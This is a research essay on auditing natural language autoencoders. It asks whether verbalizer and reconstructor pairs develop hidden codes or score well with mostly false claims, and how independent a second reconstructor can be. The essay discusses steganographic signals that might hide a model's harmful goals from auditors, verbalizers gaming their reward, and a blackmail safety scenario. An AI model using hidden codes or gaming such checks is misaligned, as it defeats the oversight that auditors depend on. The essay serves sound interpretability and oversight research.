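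Audrey Anurin's *Natural language autoencoders are summarizers, but do they have to be?* (2026) comes closest to a swap on real models. According to Denamganaï, Anurin gave descriptions by one model's verbalizer to another model's reconstructor and found them still usable, with a loss equivalent to roughly 20–60% of what reinforcement learning had added. For an NLA whose FVE rose from 0.35 after the warm start to 0.70 at the end, that would be a loss of 0.07–0.21.

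This result suggests that much of what these descriptions convey is not private to one verbalizer and its reconstructor. The loss is harder to interpret. It could come from a private code, but the two target models may also represent the same text differently, and each reconstructor is adapted to its own verbalizer's style. The success could also be partly due to conventions that both NLAs learned from similar warm-start summaries.

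A closer test would use several NLAs for the same target model. Bazzani and Mossing trained twelve for Qwen3-8B, using four recipes with three seeds each, all on activations from the same layer. They don't report swapping descriptions between NLAs, but giving each verbalizer's descriptions to the other eleven reconstructors would require no further training. This could reveal codes that arose during reinforcement learning, but probably not those inherited from the warm start, because every NLA started from summaries written by the same model.

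## Why can false claims about a real model's activation pass the check?

False claims about a real model's activation can pass the check because any competent reconstructor may come close to the activation if the description gets the gist of the text right, even when many details are wrong. The evidence from NLAs of real language models points mostly to this problem, and swapping reconstructors would probably not reveal it. An independent reconstructor did expose the codes in Dingeto's template worlds, but that was because only the pair that had developed the codes could use them.

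### Tests for codes in real NLAs

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for hidden messages in the descriptions from their Claude NLAs. They paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled the bullet points or translated them into French, then scored each altered version with the co-trained reconstructor. Each change lowered FVE only slightly, and the drop did not grow over training. If the descriptions had carried information in odd word choices or the order of their points, FVE should have fallen much more.

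Cutting the descriptions to two or three sentences lowered FVE substantially, as did the coherence rewrite described earlier. Both edits remove information, so the drop isn't clear evidence of a code. But the contradictory claims that the rewrite removed cannot all be true, so the reconstructor may have been using some false ones. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of such contradictions. The source text gave Di'Jonn Grizzell as the real name of a performer with the stage name Jonn Hart. An NLA for Qwen2.5-7B gave his real name as Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell in one sentence. All three names are wrong, but together they convey that the text is revealing someone's real name, and perhaps that the surname ends in "-ell".

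Dingeto made similar changes to descriptions of 598 web passages by the released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B.

| Change to the description | *r* | Share of the score kept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 | 100% |
| Paraphrase | 0.75 | 89% |
| Mask the function words | 0.72 | 85% |
| Substitute synonyms | 0.70 | 83% |
| Shuffle the words | 0.32 | 37% |
| Mask the content words | 0.04 | 4% |

Paraphrasing doesn't cause a large loss, as it would if the reconstructor relied on a code that depended on exact wording. The reconstructor seems to respond to meaning instead. The loss from shuffling is harder to interpret because it could occur without a code. Word order helps determine meaning, and shuffled text is unlike anything the reconstructor was trained on.

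Dingeto also takes these results as direct evidence that the score depends on gist. The masking result alone can't show this, because a description's content words include both its general terms and its names and places. Separating their effects requires testing individual claims.

A code made of false claims would survive paraphrase and translation because both keep the claims. A swap could expose it, so running both tests would be useful. If reconstruction gets slightly worse after paraphrase but much worse after the swap, and controls rule out a weak reconstructor, that would suggest a code made of claims.

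Lek and colleagues report a training diagnostic that comes close to a swap. In one of their own runs on Qwen2.5-7B, they used a frozen reconstructor to score descriptions from before and after the first 200 updates. The score rose from 0.332 to 0.466. A frozen reconstructor can't adapt to new conventions, so at least part of the verbalizer's improvement was in a form the reconstructor could already use.

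Over the same updates, the co-trained reconstructor improved by 38.8 units on that run's reward scale for the newer descriptions, but by only 5.7 for the older ones. It had mostly learned to use what the verbalizer was now writing. Some of the improvement could come from a private code, but adjusting to a new style or a new mix of topics would have the same effect. The frozen reconstructor also came from the same project, so its agreement is weaker evidence than agreement from a separately trained one would be.

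These results suggest that the scores probably don't come mainly from codes in word choice or word order. Large NLAs could still be using some false claims as a code.

### How the gist can carry a score

Bazzani and Mossing give an example in which an NLA got the gist right and the details wrong. The source text announced an event with Cornell gift cards as a prize, and broke off partway through a sentence about what the Korean Language Program would like to raise awareness of. Their ordinary NLA for Qwen3-8B produced a description of a student organisation at UC Berkeley and a Korean language club at Loyola Chicago, but correctly gave the text's final words as "awareness of".

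Neither Berkeley nor Loyola appears in the printed passage. But the description does convey that the text promotes Korean studies at an American university and that the next words should name what is to be made better known. Much of the activation probably depends on that information. "Loyola Chicago" could help a reconstructor even without a private convention, because the name of any American university would move the reconstruction in roughly the right direction.

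A made-up example shows how little false details can lower *r*. Suppose a description contains one claim about the gist and four specific claims, and the co-trained reconstructor gives it an *r* of 0.84, with 0.80 coming from the gist and 0.01 from each specific claim. If the verbalizer gets all four specifics wrong and the wrong versions contribute nothing, four of the five claims are false, but *r* falls only to 0.80, a drop of about 5%.

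An independent reconstructor would not detect the errors any better. Suppose it is somewhat weaker and scores 0.70 from the gist, plus 0.00875 for each true specific. When the specifics are false, its score falls from 0.735 to 0.70, which is also about 5%. The evaluator gap narrows slightly, from 0.105 with the true description to 0.10 with the mostly false one.

False specifics might mislead a reconstructor. If each one lowered the co-trained score by a further 0.01, the score would fall to 0.76, a total loss of 0.08. That is still less than the 0.09 that the released Qwen NLA lost when Dingeto paraphrased its descriptions.

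Testing single claims wouldn't identify the errors in this example either. Replacing a true specific lowers the co-trained score by 0.01, which is below the lowest threshold Dingeto used (0.02), so the test would class all four specifics as padding whether they were true or false. The auditor would know not to rely on them, but wouldn't know which ones to reject.

Training does little to correct such errors. A reconstructor does best by outputting the average of the activations that go with a description. If the university's name adds no information about the activation beyond the gist, that average is the same for every name, and so is the verbalizer's reward. Omitting the name would earn the same reward. But the warm start taught the verbalizer to write detailed descriptions, and the Kullback–Leibler penalty keeps it close to that style, so learning to omit the name would probably incur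 a larger penalty than inventing one.

Some false claims also lower *r* less than others. In another experiment, Dingeto edited descriptions from an NLA for Pythia-160M, the small model he had trained further with RECAP, by replacing a true word with one that did not occur in the recent text. A randomly chosen false word lowered *r* by 0.173. When he instead tried all the absent words on his list and kept the one with the highest score, *r* fell by only 0.022, which is 87% less. Reinforcement learning also favours the wording that scores best, so the false claims that survive training may tend to be those that lower *r* the least.

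### Why a true claim may not raise the score

Reconstruction can also fail to reward a true claim, which matters when an auditor finds that a claim is ungrounded. Lek and colleagues prove this for activations and reconstructions of length one. If μ is the average of the activations *H* that fit a description, and *u* is the reconstructor's output, then

average ‖*H* − *u*‖² = 2 − 2(μ · *u*)

The best *u* points in the same direction as μ, which gives an error of 2 − 2‖μ‖. The description therefore affects the best possible error only through the length of the average μ.

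In their example, an activation is equally likely to point right, left, up or down. The description "horizontal" is true and rules out two of the four directions, which is one bit of information. But right and left average to zero, as do all four directions, so the error is 2 with or without the description. Adding or deleting "horizontal" doesn't change the verbalizer's score. An ungrounded claim can therefore be true, even with the best possible reconstructor.

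### The audit of the released Qwen NLA

Dingeto measured how much the released Qwen2.5-7B NLA depends on its specific claims. A language model picked out 1,517 salient claims from descriptions of web text. He then applied the claim-replacement test to each one, using the co-trained reconstructor.

| Threshold τ | Grounded claims | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 4.2% | 3.2–5.2% |
| 0.05 | 2.1% | 1.5–2.9% |
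| 0.10 | 1.6% | 1.0–2.2% |

At the middle threshold, the reconstruction depended on about 32 of the 1,517 claims, although the descriptions had an average *r* of 0.84.

Dingeto calls these figures lower bounds because the test misses a lot. In a control, he appended candidate topics to descriptions and ranked them by reconstruction score. In only 28% of cases, this recovered a topic he knew the activation encoded. If the replacement test missed grounded specifics at the same rate, the real share at the middle threshold would be 2.1%/0.28, or about 7.5%. This estimate is rough because the test may detect topics and specifics at different rates, but it suggests that most specifics would still be ungrounded after a correction of this size.

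The figures also combine true and false claims. The next experiments suggest that most of the claims in this NLA's descriptions are false, and replacing one wrong name with another often gives the reconstructor no better or worse information. The audit therefore shows that the score hardly depends on the specifics this verbalizer writes, but not that correct specifics would matter as little.

The verbalizer may have had to guess the specifics. Dingeto fitted probes to the activations, and they recovered specific facts with about 6% accuracy after correcting for chance, compared with about 18% for gist. Averaging the activations over many positions raised accuracy for gist to about 50%. Accuracy for specifics was the same at every layer from 16 to 27. He concludes that most of the missing specifics are not in the activation, unlike in the template worlds, where the verbalizer sometimes misstated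 content that probes could recover.

That conclusion depends partly on how one reads the activation. For 316 false claims whose correct value was a single token, Dingeto applied the target model's own output layer to its intermediate activations. At the layer the NLA describes, the correct token was among the 50 highest-ranked tokens in only 0.6% of cases. At layer 27, near the end of the network, this rose to 10.1%, while a trained probe found the correct token in only 6.0% of cases. So some details become readable later, in a form that suits the model's next-token predictions, though most of the missing values still did not appear.

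If the details are absent, training the verbalizer harder should not help much. Dingeto tried two ways of rewarding it for grounded text. Both raised the reward, but the share of grounded claims stayed about the same, at 2.5% and 2.0% at the middle threshold. The reward rose because the verbalizer merged and repackaged its sentences. When a judge that could check the facts picked the best of five descriptions, the share of false claims fell only from 75% to 69%.

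### Right activation, wrong account

Denamganaï tested the same released NLA by comparing whole descriptions. For each of 40 conversations, he gave the co-trained reconstructor the verbalizer's description of the activation and eight descriptions of activations from other conversations. In all 320 comparisons, the reconstruction from the right description was closer to the real activation than the reconstruction from the other description.

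He then had a language model write false versions of the right description, each changing one claim and keeping at least 96% of the wording. For each conversation, he calculated the share of these versions that the original beat. The average share was 60.2%, where guessing would give 50%. The standard error was 6.7 percentage points, which puts the result about one and a half standard errors above chance. The descriptions matched their own activations very well but barely helped in choosing between two versions of one claim.

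His test labels the original claim as true and the altered version as false, which assumes that the verbalizer's own description was true. He acknowledges this weakness in part. The assumption is doubtful for this NLA, so many of the alterations may have replaced one error with another. In those comparisons, even a reconstructor that tracked truth perfectly would not consistently favor either version. Repeating the test with claims that someone had first checked against the conversation would give a fairer measure.

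Denamganaï suggests that the problem may be general. He conjectures, without proof, that if a reconstructor responds smoothly to text, two descriptions that differ in one claim will give nearly the same output, whichever is true. This would apply equally to an independent reconstructor, but a reconstructor need not respond smoothly. In Dingeto's RECAP runs, replacing one correct word in the description of Mia's story lowered *r* by about a third of the scale. That description had only five slots, and the target model had learned to keep the word easy to read. Longer descriptions of ordinary activations seem much less sensitive.

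### Which claims are true

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the claims in descriptions by their Opus 4.6 NLA. Claude Haiku 4.5 extracted the claims that the source text could confirm or refute, judged them, and sorted them by specificity into themes, entities and details. For a text about Korean history, a theme claim might be that the text concerns records of the Joseon dynasty, an entity claim that it mentions a figure named Jungjong, and a detail claim that it contains a particular quotation.

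The text supported the descriptions' claims about themes more often than their claims about specific details. The false claims were usually related to the text's subject. For instance, one description of a passage about Korean historical records named the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a real Korean historical source that the passage did not mention.

This pattern could also explain the result of the claim-deletion test, in which removing true claims damaged the reconstruction more than removing false ones. The true claims were more often themes, and themes probably matter more for reconstruction whether or not they are true. The test could therefore seem to show that the reconstructor is sensitive to truth when it is only sensitive to gist. Comparing true themes with false themes, and true details with false details, would separate the two explanations. Related false claims also mattered more than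 unrelated ones, as we would expect if false details help by conveying the topic.

They found that repetition was a more useful sign of truth. They ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text and checked how often a claim about the final token had also appeared at the earlier ones. Claims that recurred were more likely to be true, so they advise giving more weight to repeated themes than to single details. But a repeated claim could still be wrong, because neighbouring activations are similar and could lead the verbalizer to make the same mistake.

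### A reader that makes predictions

Lek and colleagues used another kind of independent check. They gave descriptions to DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a language model, and asked it questions about the source texts. The model saw only the description, the question and the possible answers. It had taken no part in training the NLAs, so, like an independent reconstructor, it could not have learned the pair's conventions. Unlike a reconstructor, it answered in words instead of producing an activation.

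Getting an answer right might require only the gist, so they built 658 pairs of closely related texts. One text might say that Alice lent Bob a book, and the other that Bob lent Alice a book. For each pair they wrote a question that the two texts answer differently, such as who lent the book. The reader answered once with the description of the right text (the matched description) and once with the description of the other text (the mismatched one). They then computed

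separation = ln(*p*(correct answer with the matched description) / *p*(correct answer with the mismatched description))

A description gives a separation of zero if it mentions only that a book was lent, and a positive separation if it conveys who lent it to whom.

They ran this test on NLAs they had trained with the standard recipe for Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B and Apertus-v1.5-8B. The separation was about 0.6–1.1 nats after the warm start and rose to 1.2–2.4 nats within a few hundred updates of reinforcement learning. The matched description now made the correct answer roughly 3 to 11 times as probable as the mismatched one did. The verbalizer receives only an activation, so any information that distinguishes one text from its close neighbour must come from that activation. Reinforcement learning had therefore added information to the descriptions that an outside reader could use by taking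 the words in their ordinary meaning.

Lek and colleagues split the separation into the gain from a matched description and the penalty for a mismatched one. The gain over no description rose from 0.19–0.29 to 0.31–0.49 nats. The reader was at chance without a description, so the later gain corresponds to giving the correct answer a typical probability of 68–82%. The penalty was larger, and rose from 0.44–0.83 to 0.91–1.86 nats.

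The logarithm alone can make the penalty about twice the gain, so the larger penalty doesn't show that the descriptions mostly mislead. Each question is asked about both texts in a pair and has only two answers, so a description that supports the correct answer for its own text must count against the correct answer for the other. If the reader always gives 80% to the answer that fits the description it has, the gain is ln(0.8/0.5) = 0.47 and the penalty is ln(0.5/0.2) = 0.92.

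In a separate test, the same DeepSeek model, this time with access to the source text, split each description into claims and marked each one as supported, contradicted or unsupported by the text. It left out predictions about later text and claims about hidden computation. The results for the four NLAs that Anthropic's researchers released show both how useful and how inaccurate the descriptions were.

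| Target model | Source properties identified | Continuation picked out of ten | Claims unsupported or contradicted | Share of the text in such claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.4% | 98.0% | 92.6% | 74.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84.7% | 96.6% | 83.1% | 67.5% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85.7% | 98.2% | 76.3% | 55.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7% | 99.0% | 76.4% | 56.9% |

With descriptions from the Qwen NLA, the reader picked the real continuation of a text from ten candidates 98% of the time, even though 93% of the claims in those descriptions were unsupported by the text. The reader may need only the gist for this task if the other nine continuations are about different subjects. The paired questions are harder, and the reader did well on them but was far from certain.

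These results can be reconciled with Dingeto's finding that hardly any specific claims are grounded. The reader's questions have two possible answers, and a partly wrong detail may be enough to choose between them. A description with the wrong woman's name still conveys that the text is about a woman. Lek and colleagues also took each activation from the end of the text, where the relevant words may have been quite recent. So descriptions can convey more than the topic even when their names, quotations and places are mostly invented.

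The percentages are based on whether the source text supports each claim, as judged by one language model. A claim that the text contradicts might occasionally be true of the activation, for example if the target model misread the text. Such cases are unlikely to account for three quarters of all claims, and auditors usually read these claims as statements about the text.

Reconstruction scores did little to reveal these errors. Lek and colleagues trained an NLA for Qwen2.5-7B that reached an FVE of about 0.75, close to that of the released NLA, but 83.7% of its claims lacked support, compared with 92.6% for the released one. In their three runs, unsupported claims and badly written passages both became more common as FVE rose. This doesn't prove that better reconstruction causes false claims, because both could simply change with the length of training. In the Claude NLAs, the rate had stayed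 roughly flat.

A method called Flow-NLA reduces the problem somewhat by changing the reconstruction objective. The reconstructor receives the description together with a noisy copy of the activation, and learns to remove the noise. The verbalizer's reward depends on how much its description helps. A true claim like "horizontal" can now increase the reward, because it can rule out "up" when the noisy copy lies between up and right. Compared with the standard recipe, Flow-NLA lowered the share of unsupported claims from 84% to 72% for Qwen, from 78% to 61% for Gemma and from 81% to 73% for Apertus, and the descriptions were about equally useful to the reader. But most claims were still unsupported, and the new reward doesn't require the text to support them.

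### What a swap would probably find

None of these experiments gave a released NLA's descriptions to an independent reconstructor for the same target model, so we can only infer what would happen. The check would probably pass many descriptions whose specific claims are mostly false, because the scores hold up when the descriptions are paraphrased, an outside reader can use the descriptions, and the co-trained reconstructor hardly depends on the specifics. A reconstructor trained on another author's descriptions should learn what activations go with an announcement by a Korean programme at an American university, and the false detail "Loyola Chicago" would do little to worsen its estimate. Audrey Anurin's cross-model test also fits this prediction, since descriptions stayed usable with another model's reconstructor.

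The prediction could be wrong. If an independent reconstructor did poorly on the NLA's descriptions, and the controls showed that it was neither too weak nor unfamiliar with their style, then gist alone would not explain the co-trained reconstructor's score.

If the prediction is right, an auditor needs to check the claims themselves. Auditors can compare claims about the source text with the text, as Lek and colleagues did, but they often want to know things that the text can't show. In one of Anthropic's safety tests, Opus 4.6 had an opportunity to blackmail an engineer and did not take it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that descriptions of its activations portrayed the scenario as an artificial one meant to manipulate the model, a suspicion that did not appear in its written reasoning. They supported their reading with separate experiments, such as testing whether these descriptions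 became less common when the scenarios were more realistic. A reconstruction score could not have replaced those experiments, because a false claim about what the model suspects might lower the score as little as a false claim about a university.

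## How independent can the second reconstructor be?

Separate training keeps the second reconstructor from learning the audited pair's habits directly, but both reconstructors can still pick up the same habits from a common source. If *s* is the chance that they share a code, their agreement can multiply the odds that the descriptions carry their ordinary meaning by at most 1/*s*, and this limit is lower when a shared code is more likely.

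### Common sources

An auditor will usually build the second reconstructor from the target model, as the developers built the first, because a shortened copy of the target model already produces activations similar to the ones it has to predict. Both reconstructors then inherit any odd associations the target model learned in pretraining. Suppose the word "lantern" produces nearly the same activation as "harbour", for no reason an English speaker could guess. If the verbalizer starts to write "lantern" for stories about harbours, both reconstructors will return something close to the harbour activation.

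The same model may also have written the training descriptions for both reconstructors. Anthropic's researchers used Claude to write their warm-start descriptions, and so did Bazzani and Mossing. An auditor who needs several hundred thousand descriptions might well choose Claude again. Any systematic mistakes in Claude's descriptions would then be in both reconstructors' training data.

Correlations in ordinary text have a similar effect, as with the false name "Loyola Chicago". Suppose a passage is about Jungjong, a sixteenth-century king of Korea's Joseon dynasty, but the description names the fifteenth-century king Sejong. Any competent reconstructor would still be guided towards the right dynasty by the wrong name. Changing the author, the documents or the base model would not remove the association between Sejong and the Joseon dynasty, because it is correct.

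### Different documents, same false descriptions

Changing only the second reconstructor's training documents can leave a serious error in place. This is an inference from how reconstructors learn, not an experimental result. The MATS team that gave an NLA a deliberately false warm start did not test it, because they scored the NLA's descriptions only with the reconstructor trained alongside it.

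In the four-place example, suppose the writer of the training descriptions always names the next place in the list instead of the correct one. The developers train their verbalizer and reconstructor on this writer's descriptions of 100,000 stories. The auditor trains a second reconstructor on the same writer's descriptions of 100,000 other stories. The two training sets share no stories, but both contain the same error, so the verbalizer learns to write "market" for a forest story and both reconstructors learn to return the forest activation for "market". Both reconstructors have an FVE of 1 and the evaluator gap is zero, even though every description is false. A reconstructor trained on correct descriptions would have recovered none of the activations.

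A real author would not be wrong so consistently, but both reconstructors can still learn an error if it is regular in the cases where it occurs. For example, if a summarizer calls every article that contains statistics a "scientific study", both reconstructors will learn to treat the phrase as a sign of statistics. The phrase will then be grounded for both, even when the article is an advertisement.

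To detect this problem, the auditor needs some descriptions from another source, either written by people or generated from a record of the true content. Held-out descriptions from the original source wouldn't reveal it, because the second reconstructor would score well on those too. In the four-place case, this reconstructor would return the forest activation when given a correct description of a market story, which would make the error obvious.

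### Separately written programs

Software engineers have tested whether separate development produces independent errors. In N-version programming, several people or teams write the same program separately, all the versions run on each input, and the system uses the majority output. Some engineers also proposed testing safety-critical software by running two versions on many inputs and accepting the output wherever they agreed. An auditor might similarly accept a description when two reconstructors agree on it. Both uses of N-version programming assume that separately written programs rarely make the same error.

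In 1986, Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* tested a closely related assumption, that separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine wrote 27 versions of a small anti-missile program that decided from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each version had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more and compared the results with those of a program that had already been run on several million test cases.

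Six of the versions never failed, and even the least reliable succeeded on 99% of the tests. If the versions had failed independently at the observed rates, two or more would have failed together on about 127 of the million tests. This happened on 1,255 tests, and on two of those, eight versions failed at once.

Some versions contained the same mistake. To decide whether three points lay on a straight line, more than one student computed the angle they formed, then checked for zero degrees but forgot 180. This made one version fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. In a preliminary analysis, about half of the faults involved two or more programs, and every common fault appeared at both universities. As one explanation, Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder for everybody.

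Knight and Leveson's experiment suggests that people who never communicate can still fail on the same inputs, and that multiplying their separate failure rates greatly underestimates how often they fail together. An auditor who multiplies the likelihood ratios of several reconstructors because they were trained separately may make the same error. We can't estimate the size of that error from the experiment. Knight and Leveson warn that their result comes from one application, and they later defended the study against supporters of N-version programming in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

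### Language models with the same wrong answers

Different language models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on average, compared with 13% if they had picked wrong answers at random. For 71 models on a second set of questions, the figure was 60%, compared with 33% at random.

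Some wrong answers are more plausible than others, so even unrelated models would probably agree more often than random choice predicts. But on the larger set, models also agreed on wrong answers about 8 percentage points more often if they had the same architecture, and about 7 points more often if they came from the same company. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even after allowing for company, architecture and size. An auditor who replaces one strong base model with a strong model from another company may therefore gain less independence than expected.

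Forecasting errors show a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, whereas the errors of human forecasters typically correlate at 0.1–0.3. Some correlation is unavoidable for both people and models, because most forecasters will be wrong together when something unlikely happens.

Adding more models doesn't necessarily help. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of fifteen models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the fifteen was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the correct answer was often outvoted.

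These findings also apply to checks of individual claims, because a language model usually does them. Kim and colleagues found that model judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same one. If Claude wrote the warm-start descriptions and also checks the final ones, it may accept some of its own mistakes.

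### Traits that pass between related models

Two models can also share associations that no reader would notice. Cloud and colleagues demonstrated this in 2025 with subliminal learning, to which the MATS team compared its NLA's false claims. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes how a teacher model is told to love cats and then continues lists of random numbers. The experimenters keep only the replies that consist entirely of correctly formatted numbers, and fine-tune a student model on them. The student never sees the instruction, but it often starts naming the cat as its favourite animal.

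*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) reviews several explanations of subliminal learning. In one, raising the probability of a word such as "owl" also raises the probability of certain unrelated tokens, which then appear more often in the teacher's output. A student with the same base model has the same links, so training on those tokens may raise the probability of "owl". If this is right, a link like the imaginary one between "lantern" and "harbour" is plausible.

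The effect is much weaker between different base models. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer in either direction between Qwen and OLMo, another open model. After training on numbers from an OLMo teacher that had a preference for cats, a Qwen student named cats 1.2% of the time, down from 2.0%. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that skill at counting letters can transfer when a student is fine-tuned on a skilled teacher's answers to ordinary instructions. A student with the same base model as the teacher improved by 16.8 percentage points. A student with a different base model scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control.

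"Same base model" covers several things, including the initial weights and the order of the training data. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) separated these two by using versions of Pythia-160M that differed in one or both. For each combination, they counted the students that favoured the teacher's animal more than any control student did.

| What teacher and student shared | Students above every control | Median increase among those students |
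|---|---|---|
| Everything | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Initial weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order, but not initial weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

The medians exclude students that didn't beat every control, so the typical effect in the last three rows was even smaller. But one student in the last row gained 61 points. A second reconstructor from a different pretraining run would probably lose most of these hidden links, but it might keep some.

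The training method also affects transfer. Nief and colleagues concluded that subliminal learning is an artefact of low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small add-on to a network instead of all its weights. Feng and colleagues dispute this. With 25,800 number sequences, a student with the smallest possible add-on named the cat 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student, but full fine-tuning also transferred the trait with far more data. An auditor who uses LoRA to save computing power may therefore make the second reconstructor more likely to pick up hidden habits. However, none of these experiments involved reconstructors.

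For the NLAs of open models such as Qwen, Claude wrote the descriptions and a different base model learned from them, so the results on numbers suggest that little would pass in this way. The risk is greater with an NLA for a Claude model, because the model that wrote the descriptions and both halves of the pair are related models.

Descriptions are also prose, which can carry traits between model families. In phantom transfer, a student model learns a preference, such as a liking for the United Kingdom, from a teacher model's answers to ordinary instructions, even after filtering removes answers that refer to it. According to Feng and colleagues, later work found that people and language models can often still detect traces of the preference in the text. Such traces work through meaning, so using a new base model for the second reconstructor wouldn't stop them, though changing the author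 of the descriptions might.

### How distant should the second reconstructor be?

All this favours a second reconstructor with a different base model and a different author. But a reconstructor built from a different base model may reconstruct the target model's activations less accurately. A shortened copy of the target can partly repeat the target's own processing when it reads a description, whereas another network has to learn from examples how the target would represent the same content.

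Dingeto found that probes fitted to one of his target models recovered nothing from another with a different random seed, in all six pairs he tried. The same kind of affine map that repaired his outdated probes also repaired these, so most of the difference was in how the activations were arranged. This is encouraging because a reconstructor learns such a map during training anyway, but his target models were tiny and were all trained on the same simple stories.

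The earlier formula shows what the auditor gains and loses. As before, *a* is the chance of agreement when the words have their ordinary meaning, and the chance of accidental agreement is 0.05. The other values are again made up.

| Second reconstructor | *a* | *s* | Agreement favours ordinary meaning by | Failure favours a code by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close relative | 0.9 | 0.3 | 3.0 to 1 | 7.0 to 1 |
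| Distant | 0.6 | 0.05 | 7.7 to 1 | 2.3 to 1 |

Agreement from the distant reconstructor is more than twice as strong as evidence as agreement from the close relative, but its failures are much weaker evidence. The auditor should give up only a limited amount of competence for this independence, because if *a* fell to 0.2, agreement from the distant reconstructor would be worth only 3.5 to 1, hardly more than agreement from the close relative. An auditor with the resources to train both should do so, and give the most weight to agreement from the distant one and failure by the close one.

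Auditors could estimate *s* by training several verbalizers from deliberately false warm starts, each written by a different author, and counting how often the second reconstructor gives their false descriptions a high score. The estimate would probably be too low, because planted conventions may be easier to catch than ones that arise naturally.

### Paraphrasing during training

Another way to deal with shared background is to disrupt any code between the verbalizer and the reconstructor while they are being trained. In an NLA for Claude, both come from Claude, as does the target model. If the target model had acquired harmful goals, the verbalizer and reconstructor might come to use an unnecessary adjective in the second sentence of a description as a sign of them. The reconstructor could then rebuild the activation easily, and a person reading the description would notice nothing. Anthropic's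 paraphrase tests found no clear evidence of such signals, but stronger optimization might still produce some.

One proposal is to have one or more unrelated models paraphrase every description during training before it reaches the reconstructor. The verbalizer would then get no reward for including an adjective that the paraphrasers usually drop. The idea resembles other-play, which discouraged arbitrary conventions in Hanabi by relabelling the colours, and it should add little to the compute needed for reinforcement learning.

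Paraphrasing the descriptions during training would, like the paraphrase tests, leave codes made of false claims intact. It would also make paraphrasing of little use as a test, because the describer and reconstructor could have learned signals that survive it. Testing with a paraphraser not used in training would be somewhat better, but most paraphrasers preserve much the same things.

### When the check becomes a target

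The second reconstructor also stops being an independent check if developers add its score to the verbalizer's reward. If they train it alongside the verbalizer, it becomes another co-trained reconstructor. If they freeze it, the verbalizer can still adapt to its mistakes. During reinforcement learning, the verbalizer tries many wordings, and whenever the frozen reconstructor happens to return the right activation for a false word such as "lantern", the verbalizer becomes more likely to use that word again. The score will then rise whether or not the descriptions become more accurate.

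Choosing among finished descriptions is a weaker form of the same pressure. Suppose a coded description passes the second reconstructor by accident 5% of the time, and the developers sample several descriptions of each activation and keep the one that scores highest. The chance that at least one of *n* passes is

1 − (1 − 0.05)ⁿ

which is 23% for five samples and 64% for twenty. With *a* = 0.9 and *s* = 0, a pass from one sample favours ordinary meaning by 18 to 1. A pass from the best of five favours it by only 4.4 to 1, and from the best of twenty by 1.6 to 1. This assumes that the samples pass or fail independently. Samples from one verbalizer tend to resemble each other, so the real loss should be smaller. The same arithmetic applies to a developer who tries many versions of a verbalizer and reports the one that does best in the swap.

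Selection improves truthfulness much less. When Dingeto had a judge pick the best of five descriptions, the released Qwen NLA's share of false claims fell only from 74.7% to 68.8%. A different judge measured the result, and the selected descriptions were just as specific, so the small gain didn't come from choosing vague ones. Dingeto concludes that this verbalizer rarely writes a faithful description, which leaves a judge few to choose from.

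His two attempts to reward the same NLA for grounded text also show why the final measurement should not be used in training. The verbalizer raised its reward by repackaging sentences, but a separate audit of individual claims showed no reliable improvement at any threshold.

| Share of claims grounded | τ = 0.02 | τ = 0.05 | τ = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released NLA | 4.2% | 2.1% | 1.6% |
| Trained by rejection sampling | 4.6% | 2.5% | 1.7% |
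| Trained by GRPO | 4.2% | 2.0% | 1.4% |

If Dingeto had looked only at the rewards, he would have concluded that both methods worked.

Bazzani and Mossing had more success with a short final phase that rewarded truth. Claude Opus 4.8 scored each description from 1 to 9 for accuracy, and they weighted this score to account for roughly half the variation in the verbalizer's reward. Fifty further training steps made the claims substantially more accurate and raised a vagueness rating only from 3.2 to 3.6. But Claude Opus 4.8 also judged the final accuracy, so the verbalizer may have partly learned to produce descriptions that this model rates highly. Much of the gain is probably real, because the judge was given the actual text and, in the evaluation, graded claims one at a time. Having people or an unrelated model judge the final descriptions would show how much of the gain is real.

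Deliberately edited false text can also keep a high reconstruction score, so auditors shouldn't use the score as protection against a dishonest author.

### Training with several listeners

Research on emergent communication suggests that making a speaker use the same words with several listeners could partly remedy this. In *Emergent Linguistic Phenomena in Multi-Agent Communication Games* (2019), two agents that trained together solved their task, but each used its own language and had learned to interpret the other's. The experimenters discovered this when they paired each agent with itself and it did badly. With three or more agents, a common language emerged.

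*Successful Misunderstandings* (2025) reports similar results for groups of three. In the paper, a successful misunderstanding occurs when agents coordinate even though the receiver has not done what the sender intended. These made up 44% of cases after 100 rounds of training and 6% after 5,000.

But a larger group isn't always better. The review *Emergent Communication for Understanding Human Language Evolution* (2022) describes work in which population size alone brought no systematic advantage, but larger populations developed more structured languages when the agents learned at different speeds. This fits the evidence on correlated errors, since ten nearly identical listeners provide little more variety than one.

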